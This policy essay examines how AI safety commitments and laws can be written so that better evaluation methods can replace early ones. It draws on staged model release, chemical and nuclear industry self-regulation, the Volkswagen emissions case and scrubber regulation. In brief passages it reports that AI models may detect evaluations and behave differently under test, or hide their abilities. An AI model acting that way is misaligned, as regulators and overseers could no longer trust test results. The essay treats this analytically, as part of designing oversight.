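The 2023 commitments mainly covered testing models before public release. Developers now often use a new model in their own research before releasing it. If the model has hidden faults, it could introduce errors into the next model's training, or into the evidence staff use to judge safety, before any release testing begins.

Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

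Thirty days is a long time to wait for a public analysis if the model is helping to build its successor. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. If Anthropic identified the greater risk as soon as it finished such a model, the model could still work on its successor for 16 days before the analysis was due.

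The commitment to check a model before it can do harm has partly survived because Anthropic rewrote its own rules to move the check earlier. A law that requires a report only at release would cover less of the risk each year if its wording stayed the same.

### Staged release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce fake news and spam on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had also become less useful in August, when two graduate students published a model they had trained themselves that was the same size as the full GPT-2.

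OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and made people apply for access. It removed the waiting list in November 2021, and a year later it opened ChatGPT to the public from the first day. Meta tried restricting its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody leaked it within about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version. Developers still tested models before release, but they no longer usually widened access gradually.

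The practice returned in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was very good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to repair them before attackers had a similar tool. The danger was much more specific than in 2019, when OpenAI was guessing how people might misuse fluent text. Restricting access was also easier because users sent requests to the model instead of downloading it, so Anthropic could cut them off.

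Companies restricted access when they saw a reason to, and stopped when it put them at a competitive disadvantage or the danger seemed small. This history doesn't look much like lock-in or a norm that people took for granted. OpenAI's early example may have made the idea of restricting access familiar, but Anthropic had another precedent in computer security, where researchers have long given software makers time to fix a flaw before describing it in public. The benefit of restricting access also ends when another developer releases an equally capable model, as the students' model undercut OpenAI's delay.

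### Chemical companies after Bhopal

Other industries have written their own safety rules, usually after a disaster. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Every member had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. At first, nobody outside the industry had to verify that members followed the codes, and the association did not expel companies for ignoring them.

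Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other American chemical companies using official records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and industry. Companies that polluted more were more likely to take part. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggested that without penalties, poor performers could join to share in the programme's good reputation.

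Later research on accidents was more favourable. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that taking part reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds, although their separate study found that pollution rose. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s. The programme still exists, but given these mixed results, its survival is poor evidence that it achieved everything it promised.

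### Nuclear companies after Three Mile Island

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. They grade the plant and share the results with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. The industry's insurer also considers the institute's assessments.

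These pressures did not always work quickly. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators shut it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year. Joseph Rees, who described the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), stressed that the institute could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant.

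The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Stricter regulation and longer experience contributed to this decline, along with the institute's work. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the regulator had noticed in time.

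Like the utilities, AI developers have a reason to cooperate, because an accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. A frontier developer that let a competitor's engineers inspect its laboratory for two weeks might give away its most valuable research. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord could avoid this problem, if they get similar access and someone can act on what they find.

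### What the lasting commitments have in common

The commitments that lasted were mostly ones a company could keep even if its competitors did not. Anthropic kept its weapons classifiers, which cost a reasonable amount and did not stop it from releasing models. It dropped its commitment to pause, which could have made it lose its place at the frontier. Utilities could accept demanding inspections because their customers could not switch to another supplier.

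Outside checks with consequences seem to matter more for whether a commitment works than for whether it survives. Responsible Care lasted for years without them, and companies can keep a vague promise indefinitely because nobody can show that they have broken it. The nuclear institute had inspections, an insurer and a regulator behind it, so its survival is stronger evidence that its commitments worked. But it had all three at once, and a handful of well-known cases isn't enough to tell which was essential.

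Commitments also need room for technical change. Because Anthropic controlled the text of its policy, it could move its checks from release to internal use, but it could also drop the pause. A duty to assess risk before using a model can outlast any particular biology test, provided someone other than the developer decides whether the assessment is good enough.

Whether the technique was ready also mattered. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and they were available when it needed them in May 2025. It had no comparable way to protect its models from the most capable governments, and that protection was one of the requirements it turned into recommendations. Finishing a safeguard some months earlier may therefore determine whether a company keeps or rewrites a promise, provided the safeguard is ready before the model that needs it and is cheap enough for the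 company to use even if its competitors don't.

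## Writing rules that let better methods replace early ones

A company can quickly strengthen its own safety policy or drop the hard parts. A law makes both changes slower, so lawmakers need to decide in advance how to replace a method that turns out to be poor. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily steer a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to decide how. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

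Genus and Stirling point out that people cite this dilemma far more often than Collingridge's remedies for it. He wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct, for example by keeping several technical options open or relying on many small units instead of a few large ones.

The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that governments have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They have done worse when the harm depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when its name covers many different things, as he says "AI" does. By this reasoning, a test of whether an AI system helps people break into computers is a fairly good subject for an early rule, because the harm is familiar even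 though the tool is new.

### The case for acting early

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that advised Governor Newsom before SB 53, argues for early action. It warns that "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", and its main example is the internet. The first internet protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already writing about computer crime and better security in the 1970s, but the designs changed little. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself onto 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and the commercial internet inherited them.

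Their tobacco example is more ambiguous. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that warning and opposed stronger ones, such as the skull and crossbones in a South Dakota bill. Bommasani and colleagues note that weak federal regulation then overrode state efforts, so an early rule can take the place of a better one.

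Seat belts are a clearer success. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and they have saved an estimated 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. But a seat belt does much the same job in every new car, whereas a test for AI models can stop working when the models improve. Two of the report's other successes, building codes and pesticide rules, are closer to AI because engineers keep revising the codes and regulators re-evaluate pesticides as the science changes.

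### The case for preparing first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) think the US government's hands-off approach to the internet has held up better than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. The Act required digital audio recorders to contain a system that blocked copies of copies. It was flexible about the method, since it accepted equivalent systems, but its definition of a recorder left out ordinary computers, which people soon used to copy music.

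The two accounts of the internet are partly about different decisions, one on the security of its protocols and the other on regulating the businesses that used them. Nobody knows whether a more secure internet would have spread as quickly.

Winter and Bullock want governments to start collecting information from AI companies, protecting whistleblowers and hiring people who can evaluate models now, but to leave most detailed restrictions until the need is clear. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts after a crisis will start too late. The plan's weakness is that a well-prepared agency may still lack the power to act. If it needs legislators to pass a new law, it has to wait for a policy window.

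### Five ways to leave room for revision

A performance standard leaves room for better methods because it names only the result. But regulators need a reliable way to measure that result, and The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) calls this need the approach's fundamental limitation. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly during it. On the road, they emitted more than 40 times the legal limit of pollution. Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* how truck engine makers had done much the same in the 1990s, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could have anticipated the trick. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that AI models can often detect an evaluation, so models may behave differently under test without any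 engineer intending it. If a result is hard to measure, companies may also just copy whatever example the regulator gives, as organisations did with password rules.

An equivalence clause names a method but lets companies use another that works equally well. A cautious version lists the acceptable substitutes. EPA's *TSCA acute oral toxicity* rule, which covers testing whether a chemical is poisonous to swallow, accepts three newer tests in place of the traditional one because they use fewer animals. An open-ended clause is more flexible but needs an agreed way to compare methods. The lack of an agreed comparison helped keep the mid-deck tanker out of American ports.

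Expiry and review dates deal with inattention, which kept many of the referendum measures described earlier in force. A review date may achieve little if the rule stays in force when the reviewer does nothing. An expiry date forces a decision, but it also lets opponents end a rule just by blocking its renewal. The American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick Senate vote to extend it, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for the extension.

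Legislators can also let an agency update a number or a method by regulation. Winter and Bullock show why this is needed with California's vetoed 2024 bill, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the figure much faster than legislators could pass another bill. But legislators had probably fixed the figure to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them, and small companies would not have had that assurance if an agency could change the figure. Parson acknowledges a wider drawback, that giving agencies this power shifts influence from elected politicians to technical experts.

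The power to update a law also has to cover the right part of it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that laws with compute thresholds include a way to replace compute as the measure, as well as a way to change the threshold. Several such laws have no way to replace the measure. The EU can update many details of its AI Act, but Winter and Bullock note that the Act's focus on models, rather than the companies that make them, is fixed. This focus often leaves companies unsure whether a modified model counts as a new one.

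When a standard is published in versions, a law can refer to it while experts keep it up to date. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes its guidelines for testing chemicals this way. Its Guideline 401, adopted in 1981, described a test to estimate the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals that swallow it. According to OECD (2001) guidance, this test drew more criticism on animal welfare than any other toxicity test. In 1985 R. D. Bruce proposed giving the chemical to one animal at a time, raising the next dose if the animal survived and lowering it if the animal died. The American standards body ASTM adopted his procedure in 1987, according to a report by ICCVAM (2006), a US government committee on alternatives to animal tests.

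OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) gives July 1992 as the date of the organisation's first alternative to Guideline 401, the older test. The OECD did not delete Guideline 401 until December 2002, a year after adopting updated versions of three alternatives. For more than ten years, laboratories could choose between the old test and a better one. Replacing an old method therefore requires removing it as well as adding a new one to the list.

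### What the scrubber rule rewarded

A rule can also influence which better methods people try to invent. The best-measured case concerns scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power stations. Under American law, most new coal plants begun after September 1978 had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, or 70% if their emissions were already very low. Although this was written as a performance standard, in practice it required a scrubber, because a plant could not comply just by burning cleaner coal. One of Congress's aims was to protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal.

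In 1990 Congress repealed the 90% requirement and introduced tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber. Removing 95% instead of 90% would have gained its owner nothing under the old rule, but under the new one it would free 5,000 permits, worth about $500,000 a year at a typical price of $100 each.

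The economist David Popp examined how this affected inventors. One might expect more inventions once cleaner scrubbers became profitable, but patents for controlling sulphur dioxide had peaked before trading began. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, therefore asked what the inventions achieved. He combined the patents with records of 180 scrubbers that started work between 1973 and 1997. For each year *t* he estimated the stock of useful knowledge as

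*K*_t = Σ PAT_(t−s) × *e*^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − *e*^(−0.25(*s*+1))),

where PAT_(t−s) is the number of patents granted *s* years earlier. One factor allows for old inventions becoming obsolete and the other for new ones taking time to spread, so a patent has most influence after four years. Popp then estimated how this knowledge affected the scrubbers, adjusting for things such as the price of low-sulphur coal and the regulations each plant faced.

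| | Under the 90% rule | After the 1990 law |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant patents a year | 71 | 66 |
| New scrubbers that removed at least 95% | 17% | 73% |
| Extra sulphur dioxide removed because of one patent | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Yearly running cost saved per scrubber by one patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |

The table shows the patents' effects after four years, and the $4,077 is an average for all patents before 1990. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run in both periods, but only the later patents made them noticeably better at cleaning the smoke. One year's patents in the 1990s raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.02 under the old rule.

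Perhaps the older inventions could have improved removal, but companies didn't use them until it was profitable. Popp checked this by assuming that patents took 17 years to have their greatest effect, and the older ones still made almost no difference. But the comparison includes only 26 scrubbers from after the 1990 law. By then, companies could choose cleaner coal instead, so those that still installed scrubbers may have been the ones with the most to gain from a very good one.

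Requirements can still prompt invention. A paper co-written by the historian David Hounshell on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations, found that inventors in Japan, Germany and the United States produced new controls only after strict regulation. A strict requirement can bring a technology into use, but companies then have little reason to exceed it. If an AI law sets a pass mark on one test, developers have a reason to find cheaper ways to reach it, but much less reason to make a model safer than the test can measure.

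### One rule, written twice

Return to the invented regulator who has a new test for help with computer break-ins in June and will see a better one in December. The regulator could write a fixed rule:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must run the March test, first edition. A developer may not release a model that completes more than 10 of the test's 50 tasks.

Or the regulator could write a flexible one:

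> 1. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must show by testing that the model would not give attackers substantial help in breaking into computer networks.
> 2. A developer may use any test in the annex. The first is the March test.
> 3. Anyone may propose another test. The regulator must add it within three months if an independent trial finds that it detects dangerous models at least as well as the listed tests, without failing more harmless ones.
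> 4. If a new test is clearly better than a listed one, the regulator must remove the old test after six months' notice.
> 5. Each listing ends after three years unless the regulator renews it, but the duty in clause 1 continues.

Suppose the March test detects 60% of dangerous models and the December test detects 90%. To switch tests under the fixed rule, the regulator has to reopen it, consult the companies and answer objections from those that built their procedures around the March test. If that takes two years and developers try to release ten dangerous models in the second year, the March test lets about four through.

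Under the flexible rule, an independent trial takes three months, and the regulator lists the December test three months later. For the next six months developers can use either test, and many will choose the easier one. Then the March test leaves the annex, a year after the December test appeared. In the second year, only about one of the ten dangerous models passes the December test.

The removal date also solves the switching problem described at the start, because it makes all the developers change tests together.

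But a company could also use clause 3 to propose a worse test, such as a cheap one that detects only 40% of dangerous models. The trial can give the wrong result, especially if the evaluators have few models that they already know to be dangerous. The table shows the chance that each of three tests would pass.

| To pass, a test must detect | Worse test (40%) | Slightly better test (70%) | Much better test (90%) |
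|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 dangerous models | 32% | 84% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 9% | 53% | 92% |
| 12 of 20 | 6% | 89% | Over 99% |

With five models, a higher pass mark keeps out most weak tests but also rejects almost half of the slightly better ones. With twenty models, evaluators can tell good tests from bad ones much more reliably. A company can also try repeatedly. If it proposes three different tests that each detect 40%, there is a 68% chance that at least one passes the easiest trial. The regulator could limit repeat attempts or charge for each trial, but a fee would also discourage university researchers with a good test and little money.

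Evaluators may struggle to find twenty dangerous models. They could make some by removing safeguards from existing models, but a test that detects those might miss a model that hides its abilities. Checking models again after release would help, just as measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

Another option is to make a rule easy to tighten and hard to loosen. The Clean Air Act did something like this by letting states set stricter limits than the national ones. This is simple when the limit is a number, because everyone can see which direction is stricter. Deciding which of two different tests is stricter requires the same trial as before. Popp also mentions that companies may avoid developing improvements if regulators tighten a rule whenever technology improves. Independent researchers have less reason to hold back a better test, so it helps that anyone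 can propose one.

The choice of rule also affects what the original grant was worth. Without the grant, the regulator would have started with the questionnaire, which might have stayed for ten years under the fixed rule. Under the flexible rule, the regulator would have listed the second team's test by the following March and removed the questionnaire by September, so the grant adds at most 15 months of better testing. The flexible rule would likewise have limited the damage if the early test had been poor.
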